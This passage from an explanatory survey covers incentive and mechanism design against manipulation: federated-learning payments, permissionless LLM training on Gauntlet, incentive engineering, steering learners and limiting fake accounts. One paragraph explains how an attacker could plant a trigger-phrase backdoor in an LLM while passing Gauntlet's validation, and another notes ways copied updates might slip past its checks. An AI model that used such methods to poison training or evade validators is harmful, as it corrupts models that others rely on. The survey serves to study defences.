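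Their remedy resembles peer prediction. The server charges each firm $C$ times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and divides the money among the other firms. In the example, the noise increases the firm's own charge by an average of $81C$. It also moves the average away from the other firms' messages, so they pay more and the noisy firm gets $C$ back. The net cost is $80C$, and the noise is unprofitable if $C$ is above 1/80. For $N$ firms the condition is

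$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}.$$

The scheme cannot work with two firms, because both are always equally far from their average and the charges cancel out. With three or more, honesty is an equilibrium in which each firm's expected net payment is zero. A firm will want to take part unless it cares far more about harming its rivals than about improving its own estimate. With ten firms, it joins if the weight it gives its own error is more than about 12% of the weight it gives its rivals' average error.

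If firms can't pay each other, the server can send noisier results to those whose messages look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues found a mistake in their original proof for this version when they used a language model to help translate their results into the proof-checking language Lean. A firm that ignores the server's result doesn't care how noisy it is, so nothing stops that firm from sending unlimited noise. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm relies on the shared result at least a little.

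When training runs over many rounds, sufficiently high charges keep the noise as small as the designer wants. This result rests on assumptions that neural networks do not meet, so Dorner and colleagues tested the charges on networks that recognise handwriting and classify tweets. In the handwriting task, strong noise from a third of the participants raised the final model's error score by 0.042, and a charge rate of $C = 0.00005$ was enough to make that noise unprofitable. Even at four times that rate, 90% of participants paid less than 0.006 on average when everyone was honest.

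Because the server charges participants more the further their updates are from the average, a hospital with unusual patients may have to pay more than others even though its updates are honest and particularly informative. Participants who distort their updates in the same direction also move the average towards themselves, which lowers their own charges and raises everyone else's.

### Payments between neighbours

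Participants can also gain by exaggerating their gradients. Suppose ten participants with different data train a shared estimate, and one of them doubles all its gradients. According to *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026), the result ends up about 9% closer to that participant's own ideal. Multiplying its gradients by 11 instead halves the distance.

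Chen and Wang designed payments that discourage both exaggeration and noise without a central server. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges parameters with its neighbours after every step. If $\theta_t$ is a participant's model at step $t$, the payment depends on how abruptly its movement changes:

$$\Delta_t = \lVert \theta_{t+1} - 2\theta_t + \theta_{t-1} \rVert^2.$$

In each pair of neighbours, the one with the larger $\Delta_t$ pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. If one participant's only parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.1 to 1.5, its $\Delta_t$ is 0.09. If its neighbour's goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3, its neighbour's $\Delta_t$ is 0.01, so the first participant pays $0.08\,C_t$. Both can check the amount because each has seen the other's parameters.

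If the other participants are honest, the largest manipulation that can still be profitable shrinks to zero as training proceeds. With the settings in the experiments, this limit is less than 1% of its initial value after 10,000 steps. The total gain from lying throughout training does not shrink to zero, but it stays finite however long training lasts. The step size falls in proportion to $t^{-0.55}$ and the limit on manipulation in proportion to $t^{-0.51}$, so the influence of a lie at step $t$ is of order $t^{-1.06}$. The sum over all steps is finite because 1.06 is greater than 1. If the limit on manipulation stayed constant, the sum would grow without bound.

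The designer can reduce the total gain by raising the payments, but this makes participation more expensive for some members. The proof also assumes convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In tests with neural networks, five participants formed a ring and two of them manipulated their gradients. High enough payments made honesty most profitable for those two.

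Chen and Wang exclude saboteurs who don't care about their own results. Such participants could consistently use very small gradients, contribute almost nothing, and even collect payments from their neighbours.

### Paying strangers to train a language model

Dorner and colleagues tested their payments only in simulations, as did Chen and Wang, but open training networks already pay strangers for gradients. One system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gauntlet was used to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could register without approval or identification, and contributors could sell the tokens they received.

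A *validator* measures each contribution by applying it to the model and checking how much the prediction error on a random sample of text falls. If $L(\theta)$ is the error of the current model and $\Delta$ the proposed update, the score is

$$L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta),$$

where $\beta$ is a small step size. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the contribution scores 0.002. Such scores fluctuate a lot from round to round, and in this run the validators could compare only five participants per round. Gauntlet therefore uses the order of the scores to update a long-term rating for each participant, much as a chess federation rates players. Each round, it adds the updates of the 15 highest-ranked participants to the model with equal weight.

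Participants could see one another's updates, so they could try to copy one and submit it as their own. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each participant some data and checks whether the update improves the model more on that data than on a random sample. An update scores +1 if it passes the check and −1 if it fails. If an honest participant passes 80% of the checks, its running average settles near 0.6, while a copier passes about half and averages around zero. Gauntlet multiplies the participant's rating by this average, so copying earns little. But the check records only which improvement was larger, not by how much, so someone who mixed a copied update with a little training on the assigned data might pass.

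Other rules limit the damage from a single bad update. Gauntlet scales all updates to the same size before combining them, so that nobody can take over the model by submitting very large numbers. Participants who submit late, use the wrong format or fall out of step with the current model lose a quarter of their running average each time a check catches them, which leaves about 6% of it after ten failures.

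The run lasted 20,000 rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the final model and from one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps.

| Test | Gauntlet | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 59.2 | 58.9 |

The Gauntlet model improved faster than the conventional one in the first half of the run, perhaps because the payments encouraged participants to process more data than the standard script required. So strangers can train a small model about as well as a single organisation can, at least when most of them want to be paid for useful work.

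The run provides much less evidence about attacks. In separate simulations, a participant who processed twice as much data received a higher rating and one who fell three rounds behind received a lower one, but neither was trying to cheat. Lidin and colleagues say that equalising the size of updates reduced the influence of faulty or malicious participants, but they give no figures. They also acknowledge that the system may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can do damage before its sender's rating falls.

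A backdoor would be especially hard to detect. An attacker could train honestly on the assigned data and add a few hundred documents containing a trigger phrase. The update would still reduce error on ordinary text, and a random sample would almost never contain the trigger. Gauntlet might therefore pay the attacker for the useful part of the update.

### Tests by outsiders and later runs

Other contribution scores have failed when researchers attacked them. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes an attack called ACE, by Xu and colleagues, in which attackers design updates that look valuable when the system evaluates them separately. These updates reduced the shared model's accuracy by 20–40% and earned the attackers two to three times the normal reward. Gauntlet also evaluates updates separately, but the same attack may not work against it.

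*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) tested token payments in a small experiment with 30 participants training a network to recognise handwritten digits. The system scored each update by how closely its direction matched that of the average update. One version paid participants in proportion to their scores, while the other kept the scores private and paid everyone above a threshold equally. Attackers who submitted worthless updates, such as random noise, received about 2.4 times as large a share of the rewards in the private version as in the proportional one.

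The scoring formula caused the problem, because the average includes the update that the system is grading. With ten updates per round, pure noise $\delta$ has a similarity to the average update $\bar\delta$ of about

$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{10\,\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}.$$

In round 2, the noise had a size of 2.10 and the average update 1.73, which gives a similarity of 0.12. By round 10, the honest participants had less left to learn, so the average had shrunk to 0.43 and the similarity of the noise had risen to 0.49. The noise eventually passed the threshold while honest updates fell below it, and in the worst case the attackers took all the rewards. Comparing each update with the average of the *other* updates would remove this particular bias. Gauntlet avoids it by measuring prediction error instead of similarity. But honest improvements also shrink late in a Gauntlet run, which presumably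 makes them harder to distinguish from chance.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival system on Bittensor that checks whether participants did the prescribed computation instead of measuring how useful their work is. It pays a fixed amount per unit of computation. In a form of random audit, a validator secretly picks participants, repeats part of their work and compares the results. This makes it harder to get paid for updates that only look useful, but participants can't earn more by finding a better way to train, because any departure from the prescribed computation counts as a failure.

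*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model that Gauntlet's developers announced in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters, and at least 70 participants contributed to its training. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them. It rejected the rest for reasons that included technical failures, low quality and suspected copying, so these figures do not measure how many people tried to cheat. About 20 participants worked at a time, each running eight Nvidia B200 chips (Clark, *ImportAI 449*). The cost of this hardware may deter casual attackers, but not well-funded ones.

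No exploit of Gauntlet itself seems to have become public, but its operators expect attempts. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, they destroyed half of the tokens meant for participants during the large run, then raised the share to 95% and left the rest to the winner of an optimisation contest. They planned to withhold everything if they detected any gaming. This limits what a cheat can steal but leaves little to reward honest participants.

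Gauntlet's incentives also depend on the network that issues the tokens. The developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor on 10 April 2026 in a dispute over governance, and Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* reports that TAO lost about 15% of its value. Such a fall reduces the reward for honest work and the gain from cheating, but not the value of a backdoor to someone outside the network. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that Gauntlet's part of the network continued under a new name and planned a trillion-parameter model.

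Bittensor consists of many such projects, called subnets, and their payments may not closely follow the quality of the work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) found a correlation across subnets of 0.5–0.8 between participants' earnings and the number of tokens they had staked, but only 0.1–0.3 between their earnings and a measure of their performance. By mid-April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets counted in *State of Bittensor*, a report by the trading firm FalconX, were destroying at least 99% of the rewards meant for participants. FalconX suggests that one motive was to stop participants from selling the tokens and pushing down the price.

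## Taxes and subsidies that steer learning agents

Payments can also change the behaviour of agents that aren't asked to report anything. In *incentive engineering*, an outside party called the *principal* cannot change the agents' goals or forbid any of their actions. It can only tax or subsidise those actions, and it tries to set the amounts so that the agents reach an acceptable equilibrium. The original version assumes that the principal already knows the agents' goals, so the taxes don't have to make agents reveal private information, as VCG payments do.

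### Taxes that cannot override a goal

Endriss, Kraus and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea in *Designing Incentives for Boolean Games*. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some on-off switches and has a goal, which is a logical condition on the switches that may include ones other agents control. An agent always prefers reaching its goal to missing it, and considers costs and taxes only when choosing between outcomes that both reach the goal or both miss it.

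Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) give an abstract example in *Incentive engineering for Boolean games* that could describe two programs sharing a database. The first program needs a full backup but can't make one. The second needs at least one backup, full or partial, and can make a full one at a cost of 10 or a partial one for free. Without taxes, it makes the partial backup and the first program misses its goal. If the principal taxes partial backups at 11, the full backup becomes cheaper and both programs reach their goals.

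No tax would make the second program skip both backups. If $e$ is an agent's total expense, including tax, and $\mu$ is the expense of its most expensive choice, its payoff is

$$u = \begin{cases} 1 + \mu - e & \text{if it reaches its goal,} \\ -e & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the tax, $\mu$ is 21, so a full backup is worth 12 to the second program, a partial one 11 and no backup 0. Higher taxes also raise $\mu$, so reaching the goal is always worth at least 1 and missing it is worth at most 0. A protester who would pay any price to spoil a model has these preferences. Taxes most strongly influence agents who cannot reach their goals, because those agents choose whatever costs least.

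A principal can aim for *weak implementation*, where at least one equilibrium meets its objective, or *strong implementation*, where all of them do. Suppose two agents each control one switch and both want the switches to match, while the principal wants both on. Having both on is an equilibrium, but so is having both off. No tax can remove the both-off equilibrium, because an agent that flipped its switch alone would miss its goal, so the principal can achieve only weak implementation.

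If actions are otherwise free, arbitrarily small taxes work as well as large ones, because only the order of the costs matters. But finding suitable taxes can be very hard. Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether weak implementation is possible is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class most theorists believe is harder than NP. The principal has to find a tax and an outcome, then check that no other combination of choices is better for any agent, and the number of combinations doubles with every switch.

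### Taxes with a memory

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) extends the model to agents that act in every round, forever. Goals can refer to time, such as "never crash" or "always return to the charger eventually", and agents compare costs by their long-run average. In one example, two robots care only about not crashing into each other. The principal wants them to pick apples and carry them to a basket, so it has to make every other way of avoiding a crash more expensive.

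A *static* tax charges the same amount whenever the agents take the same actions in the same state. A *dynamic* tax can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the principal wants a robot to repeatedly deliver two apples and then a pear. If a static tax makes one fruit cheaper, the robot delivers only that fruit. If both cost the same, the robot has no reason to follow the pattern. Taxing each delivery based on the previous one doesn't help either, because after an apple the robot should sometimes deliver another apple and sometimes a pear.

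A dynamic tax can track the pattern and fine the robot for departing from it. The fines must continue forever after the first departure, because a finite number of them has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds.

Static taxes are enough if the principal needs only one good equilibrium to exist. Taxes can remove equilibria that exist when all actions are free, but they cannot add new ones, so the principal can do no better than making every action cost the same. Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case computing time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

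Dynamic taxes can make every equilibrium good in some cases where static taxes can't. Hyland and colleagues show when dynamic taxes can remove a finite set of bad equilibria. In each bad equilibrium, some agent must have an alternative that still achieves every goal it was reaching. The principal must also be able to make all these alternatives attractive at once, without requiring any single agent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This problem is at least as hard as finding one good equilibrium, and nobody has found an upper limit on the computing time it needs.

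### Promises that never have to be paid

A principal that cannot collect taxes can still offer payments. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider whose only power is that people believe its promises. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half of that server's payoff. In two equilibria the agents use different servers, but they may fail to coordinate on either.

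The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one.

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: fast** | 3 + **10**, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 + **10** |

Agent 1 now does better on the fast server and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does. They end up on different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

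In general, the cheapest way to make a chosen outcome $z$ the only rational one costs

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl(U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\bigr),$$

where $U_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, $z_{-i}$ is what the others do in that outcome and $x_i$ is any action agent $i$ could take instead. The price is the total that the agents could gain by departing from $z$ one at a time, so it is zero exactly when $z$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game between two sellers, each gains 20 by faking ratings while the other stays honest. A platform would have to pay 40 a month to keep both honest, whereas someone who wanted both to fake would pay nothing.

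The outsider must be able to see what the agents do, and the agents must not make deals with each other. In the server game, agent 1 could offer agent 2 a payment of 4 to join it on the fast server. Agent 1 would then end up with 9 instead of 6, agent 2 with 7 instead of 4, and the outsider would have to pay the 10 it had promised. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2013) studies such side-payments and shows how taxes can still bring about desirable outcomes when agents can pay each other.

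### Steering agents that learn

The promises cost nothing only if the agents work out their best actions before they start. Learning algorithms have to try actions to find out what they earn, and some of those trials trigger the promised payments. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. A mediator watches no-regret learners play the same game for $T$ rounds and may pay them after each round. Its target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The *steering problem* is to choose payments so that, as $T$ grows, the share of rounds in which the learners don't play the target and the average payment per round both shrink to zero.

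Suppose two shopping sites use learning algorithms to choose between strict and lax checks on reviews. Each earns 1 per round if both are strict, 0.5 if both are lax, and nothing if they differ, because following two sets of rules puts reviewers off. It is an equilibrium for both sites to be strict, and also for both to be lax. The sites are currently lax, and a mediator wants them to be strict.

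A fixed total budget is not enough, however large it is. While one site is lax, the other loses 0.5 by becoming strict, so the mediator has to offer it more than 0.5 to switch. The sites can become strict only in rounds with such an offer and stay lax in the rest. A budget of 100 pays for fewer than 200 such rounds, a tiny share of a game with a million rounds. The sites still have almost no regret, because a site that was strict on its own in the remaining rounds would have earned nothing.

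Zhang, Farina and colleagues solve the problem with a total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who chooses its target action receives

$$p = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if all the others also play the target,} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if any of them does not.} \end{cases}$$

The extra 1 makes up for anything the player might lose because the other players are still learning. The target action is therefore better than every other action by at least the small bonus $\alpha$, whatever the other players do. Each departure from the target adds at least $\alpha$ to the player's regret. If the player's total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $R$, it can depart at most $R/\alpha$ times.

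With two players, the average payment to each is then at most $\alpha + R/(\alpha T)$. A larger bonus $\alpha$ costs more in every round but leaves fewer rounds in which the mediator must pay compensation. The bound is smallest when $\alpha = \sqrt{R/T}$. The table is for $R = \sqrt{T}$, with payments included in the regret.

| Rounds | Bonus $\alpha$ | Share of rounds off target | Average payment | Total payment |
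|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.032 | up to 3.2% | up to 0.063 | up to 63,000 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | up to 1% | up to 0.020 | up to 2 million |

These figures are for each player. The total keeps growing, but the average falls in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$.

Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves that players make. It may have to promise payments in situations that rarely arise, and these must be large to have any effect. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved that for any fixed limit on the payment in a single round, there are games in which the mediator cannot steer the players to the best equilibrium. If the limit can rise slowly with $T$, steering becomes possible, but the average payment falls only in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$, so playing 100 times as many rounds reduces it by less than half. To reach an equilibrium in which players randomise,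 the mediator may also have to tell them which actions to take.

### When the payer is an attacker

The payment rule works for any equilibrium of this kind, including a bad one. A company that sells fake reviews could offer the two sites the same payments for being lax. Over a million rounds, it would pay the two sites combined at most about 0.13 per round. If the company earned 0.2 in every round when both sites were lax, the attack would be profitable, although the sites would together lose 1 per round before the payments. A longer attack would cost less per round.

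Choosing a non-manipulable learner would not help. A learner with no swap regret also has no regret, so the payments steer it too, and they actually make the attacker's preferred action more profitable for the learner. A developer could exclude outside payments from the reward that the algorithm maximises, which would stop open bribes but probably not payments disguised as purchases or advertising fees.

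An attacker can also use its own behaviour to steer a learner, as the restaurant with good and cheap meals did. In Deng and colleagues' theorem, the optimizer can earn nearly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, but it has to know the learner's payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study an optimizer that doesn't know them.

They found that no method works against every no-regret learner. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the optimizer does, some no-regret learner keeps it from finding out enough about those payoffs, so in one of the two games the optimizer falls short of the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round. A no-regret learner can give some misleading responses because they add little to its average regret.

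The optimizer can succeed if it knows something about how the learner updates. Suppose the restaurant doesn't know how often it must serve good meals to earn the platform's recommendation, but it can see how likely the platform is to recommend it. If serving good meals 60% of the time makes a recommendation more likely, the threshold is below 60%. The restaurant can then try 30%, and after ten such tests it knows the threshold to within 0.1 percentage points. It can then serve slightly more good meals than the estimate requires, to allow for the remaining error, and earn almost the full Stackelberg value.

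This approach works against a learner that has two actions and always moves towards the better one. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also give a method for learners that have more actions and use stochastic mirror ascent, a family of update rules related to exponential weights. It works if the optimizer knows the exact rule and step sizes. With both methods, testing takes up a negligible share of a long game. A developer therefore has some reason to keep the update rule secret, although the impossibility result shows only that some learners can hide their payoffs, not that commonly used ones do.

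### Misleading a designer who learns

A principal may not know the agents' goals either. Adiga and Kraus study Boolean games in which the principal infers these goals by trying different taxes and observing the results. But an agent has a reason to respond falsely if it expects the principal to use the agent's responses to set future taxes, like the buyer who refused a good price to bring later prices down.

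*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, by Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), limits what an agent can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. A regulator offers people a bonus for greener choices, such as cycling, and pays more to those who seem reluctant. A keen cyclist might therefore pretend to be reluctant. In earlier models, the agent could declare a false profile. Here the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so the agent has to keep acting against its own preferences.

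Suppose a commuter values a day of cycling at 1 more than a day of driving. The model assumes that people choose somewhat randomly, so the commuter cycles 73% of the time when honest and 50% when pretending to have no preference. The regulator offers no bonus to keen cyclists and 0.5 per day of cycling to people without a preference.

| | Share of days cycling | Average gain per day over driving |
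|---|---|---|
| Honest, no bonus | 73% | 0.73 |
| Pretending, no bonus yet | 50% | 0.50 |
| Pretending, with bonus | 62% | 0.93 |

The commuter loses 0.23 a day until the regulator is convinced and gains 0.20 a day afterwards. Araldo and colleagues proved that the benefit from shifting the regulator's offers in round $t$, before subtracting the cost of pretending, is at most

$$V\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)D}.$$

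Here $V$ is the difference between what the largest and smallest bonuses are worth to someone who is pretending, and $D$ measures how easily the regulator can distinguish the true profile from the false one after seeing one choice. In the example $V$ is 0.43 and $D$ is 0.11, so pretending cannot bring a net gain on any of the first six days. If the regulator made all bonuses nearly equal, $V$ would be smaller than the daily loss from pretending, and pretending would never bring a net gain. The limit is also lower when the profiles are hard to distinguish, because false behaviour then changes the regulator's beliefs more slowly. But the daily loss is also smaller when someone pretends to be only slightly different, so similar profiles don't necessarily deter manipulation for longer.

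In simulations based on travel choices in London, travellers who pretended lost more than they gained, and honest travellers did better. When the regulator accepted a false profile immediately, travellers who pretended did better. Araldo and colleagues assume that a manipulator picks one false profile and keeps to it, which they consider realistic for people, who rarely plan far ahead. But a software agent could act reluctant to cycle until the bonus rose and then cycle as often as it liked until the regulator noticed, which the theorem doesn't cover.

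Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) allow the agent to adapt its lies from round to round. Their *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, from November 2026, limits the designer's loss instead of the agent's gain. The designer estimates one hidden number about the agent from noisy observations of its actions and uses the estimate to set incentives. Each round, the agent may depart from its best immediate response by some amount $m_t$. A budget $C_T$ limits the expected sum of $m_t^2$ over $T$ rounds, up to a constant factor. The designer's total regret in the worst case is then of order

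$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

The designer can achieve this without knowing $C_T$ by correcting each past observation for the effect of the incentive it had offered, then averaging the results. No learning rule can do substantially better. If the designer could tell similar agents apart very accurately, one of them could profit by imitating another.

Because the budget counts squared departures, small lies use little of it. An agent that departs by 0.1 in each of a million rounds uses about 10,000 of the budget, although its departures add up to 100,000. The designer's regret is then of order 10,000, or about 0.01 per round.

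A little manipulation can help a designer whose learning rule is poor. In one example, the rule's estimate averages only 46% of the true value, while the agent wants the designer to believe a value three times too high. A small amount of manipulation raises the average estimate to about 48% and cuts the designer's regret by 0.3%, but a larger amount raises the regret by 6%. The designer would do better to correct the rule than to rely on manipulation.

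As with corruption-tolerant bandits, the manipulator may be able to choose the budget. If the agent is patient and nothing else limits its lies, it may be willing to lie in every round despite what it loses by doing so. $C_T$ then grows in proportion to $T$, and the designer's average loss never disappears.

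## Limiting what fake and untrusted accounts can do

Most of the defences so far limit what one participant can gain by lying. A party that secretly runs many accounts, known as Sybil identities, can collect that small gain through each one.

In the example about the length of a chatbot's answers, the rater who wanted 6 could not raise the median above 4. If that rater opens two more accounts and reports 6 from each, the five reports are 2, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the median is 6. A majority vote fails in the same way. If unverified accounts get a quarter of the usual weight, the attacker just needs four times as many accounts.

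Payments for matching reports have the same weakness. Two accounts with one owner can follow the same secret random list of "good" and "faulty" without reading anything. Whenever the platform pairs them, they earn the same 50 cents as the raters who agreed to judge only length.

Online shops had to deal with fake accounts long before chatbots did. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), by Van Roy and Yan, describes a vendor that uses many identities to praise its own product and criticise its competitors'. In one incident, manipulators got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people who had looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

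### Making accounts earn their influence

A platform can make each new account nearly powerless until its ratings have proved useful. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed an algorithm that does this for one customer at a time, or for a group of customers who all see the same recommendations. It works as follows:

1. Every account starts with a small balance.
2. When an account rates an item, the platform moves its prediction of how much the customer will like that item. It makes the move small enough that a mistake cannot cost more than the account's balance.
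3. If the customer later rates the item, the platform compares the prediction's error just before and just after the move.
4. It adds any improvement to the account's balance and subtracts any harm.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the error is the distance between the prediction and the customer's rating, and an account starts with a balance of 0.01. The account praises a good film, which would normally raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The platform applies a share of that increase equal to the balance, here 1%, and predicts 0.504. The customer rates the film 1, so the account has reduced the error by 0.004, and its balance rises by the same amount to 0.014. Each such success multiplies the balance by 1.4. After 14 successes, the balance is 1.11 and the account has full influence.

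The owner now uses the account to promote a series of bad products, each time pushing the prediction 0.4 in the wrong direction.

| | Change in error | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14 honest ratings | −1.10 | 1.11 |
| First lie | +0.40 | 0.71 |
| Second lie | +0.28 | 0.43 |
| Third lie | +0.17 | 0.26 |
| All later lies | up to +0.26 | close to 0 |

The lies add at most 1.11 to the error, and the honest ratings had removed 1.10. The net damage is therefore at most 0.01, which is the account's starting balance. An attacker with 100 such accounts can do net damage of at most 1, the equivalent of one completely wrong prediction. In a later summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami call a system $(n,c)$-robust if an attacker with $n$ fake accounts can do at most $c$ total damage. Starting every account at $c/n$ achieves this, under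 mild assumptions about how the attacker behaves.

Fake accounts can't build up one another's balances. If one lowers a prediction and another restores it, the second gains only what the first loses. An account that repeats information the prediction already reflects earns nothing.

Resnick and Sami add that raters who want the most influence do best by rating honestly. This holds only if the platform measures errors with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. The example uses plain distance to keep the arithmetic simple, but that measure would reward exaggeration, as it did with forecasters.

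They also argue that attackers have no incentive to attack once the damage is limited. But as with corruption-tolerant bandits, limited damage can still be profitable. A seller can rate 14 films honestly and use the influence it gains to promote its own product. The customer's recommendations are hardly worse overall, because the film predictions improved about as much as the others got worse, but the seller has obtained a false recommendation with perhaps 15 minutes' work.

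The algorithm also holds an account responsible only for its immediate effect on a prediction. A rating can change how the system later interprets other people's ratings, and an attacker who knows the recommendation formula can often predict that effect. Resnick and Sami left this kind of attack as an open problem.

### The price that honest raters pay

An honest newcomer starts with the same small balance as a fake account, so the more fakes a platform wants to withstand, the longer it ignores honest newcomers. The table continues the example, with total damage limited to 1.

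| Fake accounts | Starting balance | Correct ratings before full influence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 42 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes, so protecting against 10,000 fakes takes twice as long as protecting against 100. Raters who make mistakes wait longer. A rater who is right 80% of the time needs about 28 ratings instead of 14, and the balance of a rater who guesses at random tends to shrink.

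Resnick and Sami proved that the algorithm discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ information from each honest rater. In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they showed that every $(n,c)$-robust algorithm must discard about that much in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. A platform needs many ratings to distinguish a random guesser from a well-informed person, and until it has them, it must restrict both.

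If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a robust system must ignore everything honest raters report. Influence limits work only if something else, such as an identity check, keeps the number of accounts down.

### Protecting an honest minority

The Influence Limiter checks ratings against those of the customer it protects. In *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Paul Christiano (2017) studies how to protect all honest users at once when the platform doesn't know who they are. In each round, a learner makes one decision for one user, such as which merchant to recommend, and then receives that user's report. The learner chooses among rules for making these decisions.

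Let $H$ be the group of honest users, $u_t$ the user in round $t$, $x_t$ the rule the learner follows and $\ell_t(x)$ the loss from following rule $x$. The group's regret is

$$\sum_{t:\,u_t\in H}\ell_t(x_t)\;-\;\min_{x}\sum_{t:\,u_t\in H}\ell_t(x).$$

The second sum is the benchmark, the loss the group would have had with the best single rule for its members. Both sums leave out everyone else's rounds because manipulators' false reports of satisfaction could hide real losses. The guarantee holds for every possible group at once, so it doesn't require a definition of honesty, and $H$ can also be a set of people with similar tastes.

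A direct solution would create a copy of each rule for every possible group of users and learn which copy does best. With 100 users there are about $10^{30}$ groups, far too many to compute. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) instead has each rule learn which users to advise. Suppose honest users are happy with merchant A, while fake accounts report that A cheated them. A rule that recommends A loses weight whenever it advises the fake accounts, so it gradually stops advising them. Their reports then hardly affect the rule, which continues to advise the honest users.

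With $M$ rules, $N$ users and $T$ rounds, the honest group's total regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T(\log M + N)}$, however many of the other users are malicious. The table gives the regret per honest user after 100 decisions each, for 10,000 users and a million rules, ignoring constants and minor terms.

| | 90% of users honest | 10% of users honest |
|---|---|---|
| Each user learns alone | 37 | 37 |
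| Christiano's algorithm | 4.8 | 15 |
| Honest users know one another and pool data | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Even when nine in ten users are malicious, the honest ones do better by sharing data than by learning alone, but only because there are so many rules to choose from. If the choice is between two products, the corresponding figure for learning alone is about 8, and sharing data with a hostile majority no longer helps. By these bounds, when a tenth of users are honest, sharing is worthwhile only if there are more than about ten rules.

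The bounds also give little protection until each user has made several decisions. A platform that knows who is connected to whom, for example through a social network, can do better. Its regret then depends mainly on the share of honest users' connections that lead to malicious users. If 90% of accounts are fake but make up only 1% of honest users' connections, the main term in the regret after a single decision falls from about 0.95 to 0.1. An additional term shrinks as users have more connections. To raise that share, an attacker would have to persuade honest people to accept its fake accounts as friends, which presumably takes more effort than creating the accounts.

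Using these connections takes a lot of computation. For one of the problems Christiano studies, deciding which interactions to allow, the time for each decision grows faster than the square of the number of users. With a million users, each decision would take more than a trillion operations, up to a constant factor.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) considers people who can do one another favours that sometimes turn out to be worthless. If Alice is meant to do Bob a favour and Bob reports no benefit, nobody else can tell whether Alice did nothing, Alice was unlucky or Bob is lying. Under the paper's protocol, each malicious user adds regret of at most order $k^{2/3}$, where $k$ is the average number of interactions per user. No protocol can reduce this below order $k^{1/2}$, because honest users need that much experience to identify a malicious one.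 For $k = 1{,}000$, these bounds are 100 and about 32, ignoring constants.

The total damage can still be large if an attacker has enough accounts. The 2014 protocol also assumes that honest users follow it, although some might gain by departing from it.

### Where learning and filtering conflict

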